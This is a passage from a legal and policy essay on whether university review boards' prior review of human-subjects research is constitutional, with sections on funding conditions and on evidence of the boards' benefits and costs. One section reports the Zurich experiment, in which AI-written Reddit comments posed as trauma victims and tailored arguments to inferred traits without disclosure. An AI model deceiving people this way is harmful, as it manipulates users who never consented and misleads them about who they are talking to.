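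Chen accepts this reasoning and supports it with *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), in which the Supreme Court said that press freedom would mean little if reporters had no protection in seeking out news. But the Court still ruled that the reporters in that case had to testify before grand juries. Seven years earlier, it had upheld a ban on travel to Cuba that was challenged by a citizen who wanted to see conditions there for himself, and said that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. The argument from preconditions therefore supports some protection for researchers, but the cases do not show how much.

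Nichols reported no judicial opinions from scholars' challenges to their own boards. The closest thing to a ruling on researchers themselves is a 1996 decision, cited by Chen, in a suit against the University of Minnesota. It went against the researchers, and the judge wrote that there is "no substantive due process right to conduct human-subject research." Chen thinks the judge went too far. The ruling concerned due process, so it leaves the First Amendment question open.

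James Weinstein, a constitutional scholar, defended the boards in "Institutional Review Boards and the Constitution" (2007), published in the same volume as Hamburger's "Getting Permission." According to Chen, Weinstein makes two main arguments. The first is that the Common Rule is content-neutral because it targets the risks of research, not its expressive parts, so any burden on speech is incidental and intermediate scrutiny applies. The second is that the rule binds private institutions only through conditions on grants that they are free to turn down. This second argument could succeed even if the first, about conduct, failed.

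Chen answers that the rule lets boards examine and change the expressive parts of a study as freely as the rest. The rule lists what a board must consider but does not limit it to that list, so a board can reject a project because it dislikes the researcher's viewpoint without violating the rule. In Chen's view, this broad discretion makes the rule content-based on its face, and because boards act in advance, it is a prior restraint that courts should presume invalid. He would keep the boards but narrow their power. They could protect volunteers' life, liberty, bodily integrity, health, privacy and property, and correct misleading consent forms, but they could not reject a study for its ideas. With those limits in place, he would extend review to research without federal funding, the opposite of what Hamburger wants.

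Chen's argument is strongest for interviews and weakest for laboratories. He relies on cases such as the Lakewood newspaper box case, where the Court objected to the mayor's unlimited discretion. But the Court limited that objection to laws closely tied to expression. It observed that a building permit is rarely much use for censorship, even when the applicant is a newspaper. Permission to draw blood is closer to a building permit, while permission to ask about politics is much closer to a permit for a newspaper box.

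Courts can treat the same law as a regulation of conduct in some cases and of speech in others. In 2010 the Supreme Court considered a ban on material support for terrorist groups, which mostly covers support such as money and weapons. The challengers wanted to teach a Kurdish group how to petition the United Nations. The Court said the law restricted speech when applied to them, and it used a more demanding test than *O'Brien*'s before upholding the ban. By the same logic, Weinstein could be right about a drug trial but wrong about an interview study.

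McDonald (2005), in *Government Regulation or Other "Abridgements" of Scientific Research*, describes research as gathering, analyzing and disseminating information, and bases his whole account on whether a law targets the communication involved or the rest. He finds no right to research as such in the First Amendment's text, its original meaning, the precedents or the country's traditions. In his view, Americans have respected free inquiry for much of the past century, but the practice is not so deeply rooted that courts should create a special right. He argues that courts should scrutinize laws that directly restrict scientific expression. They should not directly scrutinize laws aimed at experiments, though they may sometimes step in when such a law also burdens expression.

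This fits existing doctrine better than the rival accounts do, but it would let a government keep people ignorant of something by banning the experiment without restricting publication. Ram (2017), in *Science as Speech*, tries to close that gap. She finds it unhelpful to compare research with expressive conduct or to treat it as a precursor of speech. Instead, she would have courts step in whenever the government regulates science in order to suppress the production of knowledge. Her examples include bans on human cloning for medical research. A state might adopt such a ban to protect women from pressure to supply eggs, or to keep scientists from discovering things that others could use to clone a child. Only the second purpose looks like an effort to suppress knowledge.

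Officials created the Common Rule to protect people in studies, so most of it would pass Ram's test. The test would matter when a board refuses a particular study for another reason, such as to spare a company or a public agency embarrassing results. But a board can nearly always say that such a refusal protects somebody, and a court applying the test would have to decide what the board's actual motive was.

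### Publishing, asking, observing and touching

The scholars disagree least about publishing. Davidson, Chen and McDonald all treat the communication of results as protected expression, and Hamburger treats it as the center of the freedom. Review boards seldom claim direct control over publishing, but some have interfered. A board at George Washington University discovered that researchers had carried out experiments related to human cloning before getting its approval, and it made them withdraw a summary of their findings. At the University of Pittsburgh, the official in charge of the health sciences required staff to send him manuscripts that journals had already accepted, so his office could check whether the research had complied with the licensing rules. He ended the practice after some years. Arguments about dangerous conduct do little to justify these actions, because the experiments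 were already over.

Hamburger's case is strongest for research that consists of asking questions. He reports that boards tend to require interview questions in writing beforehand and then hold researchers to the script, which rules out follow-up questions and much of ordinary conversation. The AAUP describes a board that tried to deny a master's student her diploma because she had phoned newspaper executives without its approval to ask for publicly available printed material. In another report, the AAUP objects to boards that rejected surveys because the questions might embarrass adults. In 2013 the association proposed exempting research on competent adults that consists entirely of speech or writing, provided that both sides take part freely. McDonald's account also supports Hamburger's case here, since asking a question is itself expression.

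Speech alone can still hurt people in a study. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake and the stranger was an actor, but many volunteers showed extreme distress. The association's proposal would arguably not exempt such an experiment, because people deceived about what they are doing do not take part freely. Chen would let boards act against the deception without giving them power over the topic.

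Observation is harder to classify because the observer may say nothing. Hamburger gives the example of a linguist listening to how waiters talk in a small-town restaurant. If she can tell who they are and hopes to draw general conclusions, she may need a board's approval, although any customer can overhear the same talk. Several federal appeals courts have protected the filming of police officers in public, reasoning that gathering information serves speech. The state can still punish trespass and the use of hidden cameras, whether the intruder is a scholar, a reporter or anyone else. Hamburger wants the rules for research to be equally even-handed.

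Nearly everyone except Davidson considers touching and injecting to be conduct. The law of battery already forbids people to touch others without consent, so a doctor has good reason to explain what she is about to do and ask permission. Hamburger accepts this, but he objects when boards require the signed form used in surgery for conversations, where its warnings mainly discourage people from talking.

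Hamburger's main concession also concerns physical danger. He writes that the First Amendment does not prevent the government from prohibiting physical injury "or even licensing dangerous activities," as it does with drugs, if it otherwise has the constitutional power to act. But he argues that the government must define the activity by its danger and apply the rule to everyone who does it, not only to people who want to learn something.

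This gives up more than Hamburger's rhetoric suggests. His argument doesn't cover the FDA's separate requirements for drug trials, so a trial of an unapproved insomnia drug would still need permission if he won. Congress could also rewrite other parts of the system to meet his objection. In some vaccine studies, for instance, doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers with malaria. Congress could require a license to infect anyone on purpose, without mentioning research or knowledge. In practice the law would apply almost entirely to researchers, but it should be valid by his standard because the danger comes from the infection.

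The same approach would not work for a routine blood draw. If the government had to license every blood draw or none, it would license none, because hospitals could not function otherwise. Defenders might reply that this shows why a study's purpose is a useful shortcut. Hamburger would say that if an act is harmless enough for clinics to perform routinely without permission, it should not need a license.

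### What the 2018 revision left covered

The government could narrow the trigger for review without accepting Hamburger's theory, and seventeen federal departments and agencies did so in January 2017. Most institutions had to follow the new text from January 2019. It excludes oral history, journalism, legal research, historical scholarship and similar work, but only where the work focuses directly on the specific individuals the information is about. The agencies explained that scholars in these fields owe their subjects an accurate portrait, but not necessarily protection from public scrutiny.

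Under the condition about specific individuals, a biographer may interview a mayor's former friends without prior review. An anthropologist who interviews the same people to understand how friendship works in small towns is still doing research, because her findings will be about a group. The agencies said explicitly that this kind of ethnography remains covered. Political science surveys, psychology experiments and sociologists' interviews also remain covered unless an exemption applies.

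The revision widened the exemptions. Researchers who ask adults sensitive questions and record their names can now often avoid full review if a board member finds their privacy protections adequate. The revision also exempts brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand, such as having them play an online game or solve puzzles in a noisy room. An exemption is weaker than an exclusion, though, because someone usually has to confirm that the study qualifies.

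The revision also excluded some government work, including criminal investigations, public health surveillance and authorized national security operations. Annas had noted in an essay in the New Rambler Review that the 2015 proposal similarly excluded surveys and interviews by defense and national security agencies while leaving many professors' surveys under review.

In *The Big Chill*, an interview in IRB Advisor, Schrag said the final version helped scholars whose work now fell wholly outside the rule but did little to protect those still inside it from arbitrary decisions. His own university had already acknowledged that oral history needs no review, and the revision extended that policy to the whole country.

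The revision relieves many of the people who complained most loudly, so fewer researchers now have reason to sue, but it also makes the remaining distinction harder to defend on constitutional grounds. A biography names its subject and can destroy his reputation, while a survey usually reports percentages. If the government's aim is to protect people from exposure, it has stopped regulating the more dangerous kind of writing while still regulating the safer kind. A court applying strict scrutiny would take that as a sign of poor tailoring. The 2018 definition is still in force. HHS has announced that it is considering a further revision, but that revision concerns exemptions for low-risk research, not the knowledge trigger.

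### Countries that protect research by name

American scholars have to argue about preconditions and expressive conduct because the First Amendment does not mention research. By contrast, under Germany's Basic Law, art and science, research and teaching are free. South Africa's bill of rights lists freedom of scientific research as part of freedom of expression. Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be free of constraint.

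None of these guarantees has ended prior review. Germany requires an ethics committee to assess a drug trial before it begins, and South African law requires committee approval for health research. German courts ask whether another constitutional value, such as a volunteer's right to life and bodily integrity, justifies the restriction, and they need not decide whether an experiment is a form of speech. The state therefore bears the burden of justification from the start, whether the research involves physical procedures or questionnaires, but it can meet that burden with a good safety argument.

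A state can protect a field of research directly, without asking courts to treat every experiment as speech. In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 71, which created a state constitutional right to conduct stem cell research and provided $3 billion in funding over ten years, according to Keane, in *The Case Against Blanket First Amendment Protection of Scientific Research*. It also called for standards on informed consent. Keane nonetheless argues that the First Amendment should give research only limited protection.

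Chen's comparison of review laws in the United States, Denmark, Norway and Taiwan shows how countries can differ in which research they review. Taiwan's constitution protects speech, teaching, writing and publication, and its constitutional court has interpreted those protections to include academic freedom. Its Human Subjects Research Act covers research on people's bodies and personal information, but the health ministry has interpreted it to exclude social science and the humanities. Researchers in those fields still face review through a government funder, which requires proof that they have applied to an ethics committee before it pays them.

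Denmark and Norway require review only for health research, but their penalties are harsher than the Common Rule's. A Danish researcher who skips review risks a fine or up to four months in prison. In Norway the maximum sentence is ordinarily one year, or three in especially serious cases. Norway's law defines research much like the American rule does, as activity that uses scientific methods to generate "new knowledge about health and disease." Hamburger's objection to licensing the pursuit of knowledge would therefore apply there too, but the law does not cover a political scientist who asks people how they vote.

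New York State law comes closer to what Hamburger says the government may do. It defines human research by a physical or psychological intervention on the subject's body, which leaves out a historian reading letters and probably most interviews. But it exempts what a doctor does to diagnose or treat the same person, so whether a procedure needs a committee's approval still depends on its purpose.

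## Whether accepting public money makes review acceptable

Even if boards do review speech, the government has a simpler defense, which is that nobody has to take its money. Weinstein relied on this point, which Robertson made in *The Law of Institutional Review Boards* (1979) and applied to social research in 1982. According to Hamburger, Robertson also told a 1979 symposium that First Amendment rights are "negative rights," which protect a scientist from interference but give her only limited protection against conditions on funding.

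In 2001, *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), defended funding conditions by comparing them to scientific review. It argued that nobody complains when an agency asks whether a proposal is good science before paying for it, so HHS may also ask whether the risks are reasonable. The AAUP took this comparison from its own 1981 report, where the passage begins by saying that if a condition on research funds violates no right, it does not violate academic freedom. Most critics would accept that statement, but they think the condition does violate a right.

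The government cannot attach whatever terms it likes to a benefit, even one it does not have to offer. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled against California for making veterans sign a loyalty oath to get a property tax exemption. Lawyers call such a demand an unconstitutional condition, meaning one that the government could not lawfully impose directly. But the government may also choose what it pays for, so a grant for malaria research does not have to cover unrelated work. The dispute is over whether board review is an unconstitutional condition or a lawful limit on what the government funds.

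### Buying research and regulating it

In his 2004 article, Hamburger distinguished purchases from regulation. When the government buys something, it can ask the seller to give up a particular use of a right. For example, it may pay an employee to keep quiet about what he learns at work, but not about every subject. If the government instead uses its money as a substitute for a law, Hamburger argued, courts should apply the Bill of Rights as they would to a law.

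He thought the board condition was regulation, partly because it is broad. It covers harmless surveys as well as drug trials, and "support" can mean as little as the loan of a book. If officials only wanted to avoid paying for dangerous research, they could have exempted conversations. That breadth is weak evidence on its own, because large buyers often impose the same terms on every contract to save themselves trouble.

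Hamburger's point about who has to obey the condition is stronger. The university, not the researcher, receives the grant and signs the assurance. If one researcher breaks the rules, HHS can suspend the assurance that all her colleagues' grants depend on. In the late 1990s, the office then in charge briefly shut down research at about half a dozen institutions. A former head of the office later wrote that the suspensions had created "a crisis of confidence and a climate of fear." Universities therefore have good reason to police everyone on campus, including a graduate student who has never applied for a grant.

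### How review spread to unfunded research

For decades the government asked institutions for promises about research it did not fund. Each institution had to adopt a statement of ethical principles for all its research on people, regardless of funding, and most chose the Belmont Report. The assurance form also invited institutions to "elect" to apply the federal rules to all of that research. Under regulations from the 1970s, officials could count it against a grant applicant if the applicant's institution did not review studies that lacked federal funding. In the 1990s, Hamburger reports, officials apparently refused some assurances that left those studies out. A former head of a university board told him that an institution that declined to extend the rules was "urged strongly" to reconsider. Just under 500 institutions then held the standard assurance for large research centers, and only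 about half a dozen had declined.

Officials became less insistent after 2000. By 2006, 164 institutions had declined, including Harvard, Princeton, the University of Chicago and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the AAUP's *Research on Human Subjects* (2006), but the association had the impression that many of them still required the same review. That choice affected a great deal of research. At Chicago, nearly 80 percent of the projects before the social science board had private funding, the researcher's own money or no funding.

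Negligence law helps to explain why universities kept reviewing these projects. Suppose a volunteer is hurt in a privately funded study and sues the university. She has to show that it failed to take reasonable care, and her lawyer will ask why it reviewed only the studies the government paid for. If a board had approved the study, the university could offer the approval as evidence that it took care. The AAUP described this problem in 2001 and added that no university wants to explain publicly why its concern for volunteers depends on who is paying.

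Hamburger argues that officials foresaw this. In 1978 the commission that later wrote the Belmont Report observed that widespread use of boards "may create a standard of care for the conduct of all research." Hamburger accepts that the government may publish safety advice and encourage universities to follow it. He objects that the government used improper grant conditions to make board review normal, then relied on state negligence law to make it risky for a university to do anything else.

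This argument works best for medical research, where volunteers may suffer injuries that courts will compensate, but that is also where review is hardest to describe as censorship. Someone who is merely upset by a survey question will rarely win damages. The Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to state damages suits since 1964, when it overturned a libel award against the *New York Times*. A university sued over an interview could therefore argue that a court may not hold it liable for letting a professor speak without a license. But few university lawyers would want to be the first to try that defense, so the fear of lawsuits can keep boards in place even where a suit would probably fail.

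Hamburger concludes that universities act as the government's surrogates. He compares them to private groups in countries whose constitutions promise free speech but whose rulers pay or press others to suppress it. The delegation itself is undisputed. Hoffman and Berg's paper on lawsuits against boards, *The Suitability of IRB Liability*, also describes a federal system that leaves most oversight of biomedical research to local boards.

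Hamburger's argument is easiest to make for state universities, which must obey the First Amendment themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* explains that Congress may not require a governmental recipient to violate an individual's freedom of speech in exchange for funds. If review of interviews violates that freedom, a state university cannot waive it on its professors' behalf. A private university may generally restrict its staff's speech without violating the First Amendment, so Hamburger has to show that the government is responsible for the restriction. That became harder to show for unfunded research once HHS stopped insisting on review.

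### Whether consent can cure the condition

Hamburger had previously assumed that a recipient's consent could excuse a restriction if the government was really making a purchase. In *Unconstitutional Conditions* (2012), he argued that consent is irrelevant whenever a condition exceeds the government's constitutional power. He reasoned that a constitutional right belongs to a person but is also a legal limit that the people have placed on the government. Just as two neighbors cannot repeal a statute by signing a contract, a professor can choose not to use her right to speak but cannot give the government a power that the Constitution denies it.

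He gives the same answer when the government persuades a university or a state to impose the restriction. He also argues that consent does not rule out force, because the government may use the law to enforce a condition long after the recipient agreed to it. For constitutional rights, then, courts would ask whether the government could have imposed the same restriction directly, and would not need a special doctrine about conditions.

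The Supreme Court has accepted part of this reasoning. In 2006 it upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that kept military recruiters off campus, because Congress could have directly required them to admit the recruiters. But the Court has not accepted that Congress may attach only those funding conditions it could impose directly.

Even if the Court did accept it, Hamburger would still have to show that directly requiring board review would be unconstitutional. That depends on whether research is speech or conduct, so rejecting the argument from consent does little to help a researcher whose work involves conduct such as drawing blood.

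### Abortion counseling and AIDS grants

*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the funding defense's best precedent. Congress paid for family planning services, and federal regulations barred staff in the funded projects from giving patients abortion counseling or referrals. The Supreme Court upheld the regulations 5–4, reasoning that the government had limited what a project could do with federal money and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program. Congress could hardly have ordered every doctor to stop discussing abortion, so the decision is hard to reconcile with Hamburger's claim that consent is irrelevant.

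By the same reasoning, if NIH pays for a trial of an insomnia drug, it can require a board to review that trial. Hamburger answers with another passage from *Rust*, in which the Court called the university "a traditional sphere of free expression" and said that constitutional rules against vague and overbroad restrictions limit the government's power to control speech there through funding. He reads this as a warning against using universities to regulate others. But *Rust* was not about a university, so the Court did not need the passage to decide the case. The passage carried more weight later that year in the Stanford case, where a federal judge rejected NIH's control over the release of preliminary results.

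*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) better supports Hamburger's argument. Congress had offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes to prevent infection. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. It held that Congress may specify what it wants to pay for but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the program. The Court reasoned that the requirement did regulate such speech, because a group cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and disown it the rest of the time.

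The old statement of ethical principles had a similar defect, because a university had to adopt it for research the government did not fund. The comparison is imperfect, since a university could propose its own statement, and a promise to protect volunteers is less partisan than a position on prostitution. Hamburger replies that research ethics are contested too. He asks how a professor could usefully study the Ku Klux Klan if required to get its members' informed consent and forbidden to win their trust by deception.

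The 2018 revision of the Common Rule dropped the required statement. The agencies also said they planned to stop inviting institutions to extend their federal assurance to unfunded research. These changes removed much of what made the rules look like the AIDS condition. The main remaining requirement, review of government-supported studies, is closer to the condition in *Rust*. The 2013 decision doesn't support Hamburger's theory of consent either. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a recipient who objects to a condition can ordinarily just decline the money, even if the condition affects its speech.

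### The grant terminations of 2025

In April 2025, federal officials demanded that Harvard change how it governed itself, hired faculty and admitted students, and that it let an outsider audit the range of viewpoints on campus. Harvard refused, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants and later terminated many of them, citing antisemitism on campus. Harvard and the American Association of University Professors both sued. In September, federal district judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had retaliated against Harvard for protected speech and had imposed unconstitutional conditions on its funding, and the government appealed.

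Columbia, where Hamburger teaches, instead agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $200 million and accept an outside monitor, after losing about $400 million in grants. If consent makes an unconstitutional condition lawful, Columbia has little basis for objecting, while Harvard could win because it refused. Hamburger's 2012 theory avoids this odd result, since the legality of the government's demands would not depend on whether a university accepted them.

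A case from California supports his point that researchers have rights of their own. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered several agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers. Many had lost their grants because their work touched on diversity. The researchers sued in their own names, although the grants had formally gone to the university. In August a federal appeals court declined to suspend the order, finding that the government had probably discriminated against a viewpoint.

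That same month, however, the Supreme Court made it harder for grant recipients to get their money back. It voted five to four to let NIH stop paying hundreds of terminated grants while litigation continued, reasoning that claims for the money probably belonged in a special court for contract disputes with the government. Burroughs concluded that she could still decide Harvard's constitutional claims.

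These rulings don't threaten ordinary board review very much. The government told Harvard to change its hiring and admissions to keep money for medical research, whereas a board reviews the funded study itself. The Common Rule also applies to every recipient, whatever its politics. The rulings would matter more if HHS threatened a university's grants because its board had approved a study on an unwelcome topic.

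The two kinds of condition also have different origins. Huberfeld and Lawrence (2026) argue in *Executive Conditions* that courts should scrutinize conditions more closely when the executive branch uses them to pursue its own goals beyond the purposes Congress set. Congress made review boards a condition of funding in 1974, so most board review would survive that scrutiny. But an agency that demands review of research that is neither biomedical nor behavioral would need another source of authority.

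### How the AAUP changed its mind

The AAUP had meanwhile moved away from its 2001 position. In 2001 it said that a university could review unfunded research without violating academic freedom, because every researcher has a professional duty not to harm people. It also warned that boards would threaten academic freedom if they banned research they found offensive, such as work on race and intelligence. Hamburger objected that the duty not to harm people has no bearing on whether a researcher should need permission in advance.

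By 2006 the American Association of University Professors was objecting to the basic task the rules give an ethics board. Members must judge for themselves how risky a colleague's research is and how important its results might be, and must refuse permission if they think the risks are too high. "There could hardly be a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom," the association wrote. It urged universities to design separate procedures for research without federal funding.

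The AAUP's *Regulation of Research on Human Subjects* (2013) based its objection to reviewing interviews directly on freedom of speech. The association argued that nobody needs approval from a "Moral Review Board" to ask a neighbor how she votes, whether for research or to pass the time at a bus stop. Its proposed exemption for freely given interviews would cover both funded and unfunded work, so on this point the association had abandoned the argument that public funding justifies review.

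The association also wanted researchers to decide for themselves whether their work was exempt. HHS had recommended against this in 1995, after newspapers revealed government radiation experiments from the 1940s, but had not produced evidence that researchers were judging risks badly. The association suggested that a professor who lost a dispute with a board could appeal to the faculty grievance committee, which already hears complaints about academic freedom. It also opposed HHS's 2011 idea of making institutions with federal funding for human research apply the Common Rule to all their human research. HHS later narrowed the idea to clinical trials and then dropped it.

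The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson helped write the 1981 report that defended review with the funding argument, and she later chaired the committees that wrote the critical reports of 2006 and 2012. The association still did not call the boards unconstitutional. It thought some regulation of research on people was necessary, and it continued to accept review of studies that posed more than a minimal risk of physical or psychological harm.

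### Laws that apply without a grant

Some laws require review even when researchers take no public money, so the funding defense cannot justify them. The FDA's rules cover drug companies that pay for their own trials. Federal privacy rules require many hospitals and insurers to get approval from an ethics or privacy board before they release identifiable medical records for research without the patients' permission. Some laws on dangerous organisms also apply directly to laboratories. Hamburger left the FDA and privacy rules out of his 2004 argument because he thought they needed a somewhat different analysis.

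States can also require review directly. In 2001 the AAUP counted eighteen states, plus the District of Columbia, with laws protecting human subjects, though most of these laws dealt with medical research or the care of mentally ill people. Maryland went further in 2002 with a law that requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, even where they would not otherwise apply.

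As Chen observes, the constitutional problem arises when the law compels review. A sociologist in Baltimore who pays for her own interviews has made no bargain with the government. Maryland law still requires her to get a board's approval unless her study is exempt, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to stop her if she goes ahead without it. To defend that requirement, Maryland would have to show that it regulates conduct or that the danger to the people she interviews is serious enough to justify it.

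## What review boards prevent and what they cost

A government that defends prior review as protection from danger should be able to say how much harm research would do without boards and how much of that harm boards prevent. Hamburger thinks research injuries are too rare to justify licensing and that boards do serious damage by delaying and discouraging research. Researchers have measured the delays fairly well but have hardly measured how much harm boards prevent.

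### How often research hurts people

Hamburger relies partly on a survey of 2,384 research projects from the mid-1970s, which he takes from a 1982 article by E. L. Pattullo of Harvard. About 3 percent of the projects reportedly harmed a total of 158 people, and most of the injuries were trivial or only temporarily disabling. Researchers reported on their own projects, so the survey may have missed injuries they didn't notice or preferred not to mention. Boards had also reviewed these projects before they began, so the figures cannot show how safe research would be without boards.

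In a 1979 survey, Lauren Seiler and James Murtha asked the heads of sociology departments and the chairs of review boards whether they knew of any questionnaire or interview question that had harmed someone, whether from their own research, published work or even rumor. Of the 270 who replied, five knew of one case each, all involving emotional distress, not physical injury. Yet a quarter of the board chairs said they had refused a survey because its questions were too sensitive. Seiler and Murtha's results are weak evidence that such questions are harmless, since a department head is unlikely to hear about a participant who was upset. But they suggest that the boards were not responding to known cases of harm.

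Psychologists later tested the boards' assumption, after their own board insisted that questions about trauma and sex posed more than minimal risk. The Association for Psychological Science's *‘Sensitive’-Topics Research* reports that they assigned more than 500 undergraduates either to answer surveys on subjects such as rape, childhood abuse and masturbation or to take ordinary cognitive tests. The survey group reported slightly more negative emotion, but levels were very low in both groups, and the survey group found its task less mentally taxing than the test group found theirs. Undergraduates who volunteer for a psychology study may be hardier than other people, so the result does not show how a recent rape victim would react.

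Medical research is riskier, but its average danger still seems modest. Robert Levine, the Yale physician who dismissed talk of prior restraint, reviewed the available studies in 1981 and concluded that being a research subject is not particularly hazardous. Patients in trials of treatments were less likely to die or become disabled than patients in other medical settings. That comparison may understate the risk of research, because trials often exclude the sickest patients. Levine credited the good record mostly to researchers' own care, but he thought it would be wrong to conclude that research needs no restrictions.

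Hamburger adds that walking kills and disables far more Americans than research does, but he concedes that this reveals little about relative risk, since nearly everyone walks and few people join experiments. His better evidence is the Surgeon General's memorandum of December 1966, which the National Academies quote in their history of the rules. In it, the Surgeon General confirmed that boards must review social and behavioral research, but acknowledged that much of this research involved no personal risk to the subject. Boards were then too new to be the reason for the absence of risk.

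### Abuses that committees had seen

Committees had looked at two of the worst scandals that defenders of review usually cite in response to these averages. In the 1950s, researchers began deliberately infecting children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York State institution for children with intellectual disabilities. According to a National Research Council report that Hamburger quotes, an ethics committee had reviewed the Willowbrook study, and one had apparently reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study too. Neither study stopped until the press reported it. In 1969, three years before the Tuskegee story broke, a panel of experts convened by the government considered whether to treat the men and advised continuing the study.

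Hamburger concludes that medicine needed better principles, not licensing. This conclusion is only partly convincing, because those committees differed from modern boards. The Common Rule requires every board to include a nonscientist and a member from outside the institution, and the Tuskegee researchers could not have met its conditions for consent without telling the men they had syphilis. Still, the cases show that a committee offers little protection when its members share the researchers' assumptions.

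Modern boards have also approved studies that killed people. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder that he controlled with diet and drugs, and he had volunteered to test a treatment meant for babies with a fatal form of the disease. The university's board and the FDA had both allowed the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers, and had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia was above the limit in their protocol. The final consent form also did not mention that monkeys given a similar treatment had died.

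Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old technician at Johns Hopkins University, died in June 2001, about a month after inhaling a drug called hexamethonium in an asthma study. The researcher had not found articles from the 1950s that linked the drug to lung damage, and the review board had not asked for them. The board was also overloaded. The law professor David Hyman reports in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007) that until the month she died, a single Hopkins board, meeting every two weeks, had to approve 800 new protocols a year, or about 30 at each meeting, in addition to the studies already under way.

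Hyman complains that federal investigators criticized the board's minutes and its habit of deciding most protocols in subcommittees after Roche's death, without asking whether better minutes would have saved her. He overstates this, since the investigators also faulted Hopkins for missing the old articles, but he is right that investigators can inspect paperwork more easily than judgment.

Better prior review would probably not have been enough to save Gelsinger, because no board could have learned from the protocol that the researchers would later break it. The board that reviewed Roche's study could have caught the problem by searching the medical literature. Her death is therefore a reason to give boards more time and expertise for dangerous studies, which would be easier if they spent less time on surveys.

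### The Zurich experiment

A recent case from Switzerland shows what can happen when a committee spots a problem but cannot require a fix. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write more than a thousand comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The users did not know they were arguing with a machine. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor, or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For others, a model guessed the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts to tailor the argument to that person.

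The university's ethics committee had examined the plan beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not, and the committee could not make them because its opinion was only a recommendation. Swiss law requires an ethics committee's authorization for research on disease and on the human body, but not for a study of persuading strangers online. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

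The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. Reddit threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results. The university said its committee would review such projects more strictly in future.

This is good evidence that advice alone may not stop determined researchers. An American board applying the Common Rule could have refused the study, and the researchers would have needed its approval before changing their method. But a binding review might not have stopped the experiment either. A board can waive consent for a study of minimal risk, and it might have decided that arguing with a stranger on Reddit is part of daily life. Hamburger could also point out that people adopt false identities on such forums all the time without a committee's approval. The experiment deceived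 its subjects, and many were angry, but nobody has shown that it injured anyone in a way a court would recognize.

### One study before 43 boards

Researchers know most about how boards behave when several of them review the same study. In a 2006 paper, Lee Green and his colleagues described seeking approval for an observational study at 43 primary care clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted it. Another 31 sent the study to a full board, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of about nine months.

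The process took about 4,700 hours of staff time over 19 months. Most of the changes boards demanded were to the wording of the consent form, and only about one site in eight asked for a substantive change. Hyman notes that twelve sites asked for provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them. The account comes from frustrated applicants and describes one project in one hospital system, so it does not show how long approval usually takes. But it does show that different boards found the same study exempt and too dangerous to allow, and no reading of the rule supports both decisions.

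Boards also disagreed about an observational study of intensive care patients. *Navigating the Institutional Review Board Approval Process* reports that across the 36 sites that applied to join, the level of review again ranged from exemption to the full board. In another project that Hyman describes, boards made researchers spend thousands of dollars on changes such as switching the font of their forms from Helvetica to Times New Roman. Each change had to go back to all the other boards, so a request from one board could delay everyone.

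Delay is not always the boards' fault, however. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a low-risk project to improve hospital care at 14 sites. The boards approved it in an average of 14 days, but the researchers had taken an average of 45 days to submit it. Patel and colleagues think confusion about the rules may explain the slow start, in which case the boards still bear some indirect responsibility. Since January 2020, the revised Common Rule has removed much of the duplicate review by requiring most federally funded studies at several American sites to rely on a single board.

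Boards also cost money. A 2005 study of 63 academic medical centers, which Hyman summarizes, put the median cost of running their boards at $742,000 a year, ranging from $171,000 to $4.7 million. That came to several hundred dollars for each protocol, which is little in the budget of a large drug trial but can be a lot for a sociologist running a survey. Expedited reviews cost as much as full ones, probably because senior people conducted them. In one multicenter study, researchers spent 17 percent of their budget getting approval from seven more boards after their own had approved the study.

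Boards may not all catch serious flaws, which makes agreement between them more important. In an experiment that Hyman cites, researchers sent three deliberately flawed medical protocols to boards at 32 major universities, and 22 took part. The boards applied inconsistent standards, noticed only the most glaring problems and, according to one of the experimenters, suggested changes that would have made the studies worse. The experiment is more than forty years old, and boards have since gained staff and training, but it remains one of the few attempts to test whether boards can tell a bad study from a good one.

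### Political bias

The experiment most relevant to the charge of censorship tested whether boards treat a study differently because of what it might reveal. Stephen Ceci, Douglas Peters and Jonathan Plotkin (1985) obtained decisions from 157 university boards on invented proposals to study discrimination in hiring. In every proposal, the researchers would treat their human subjects the same way. In the politically sensitive versions they would look for discrimination by race or sex, including against white men, and in the neutral versions for discrimination against short or overweight people.

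Boards were about twice as likely to reject the sensitive proposals as the neutral ones. Some versions also included a real ethical problem, such as deceiving the subjects. These problems helped predict the rejection of neutral proposals, but not of sensitive ones. Boards that rejected sensitive proposals often cited the possible political effects of the findings, although federal rules already prohibited them from treating the long-range effects of applying knowledge as a risk.

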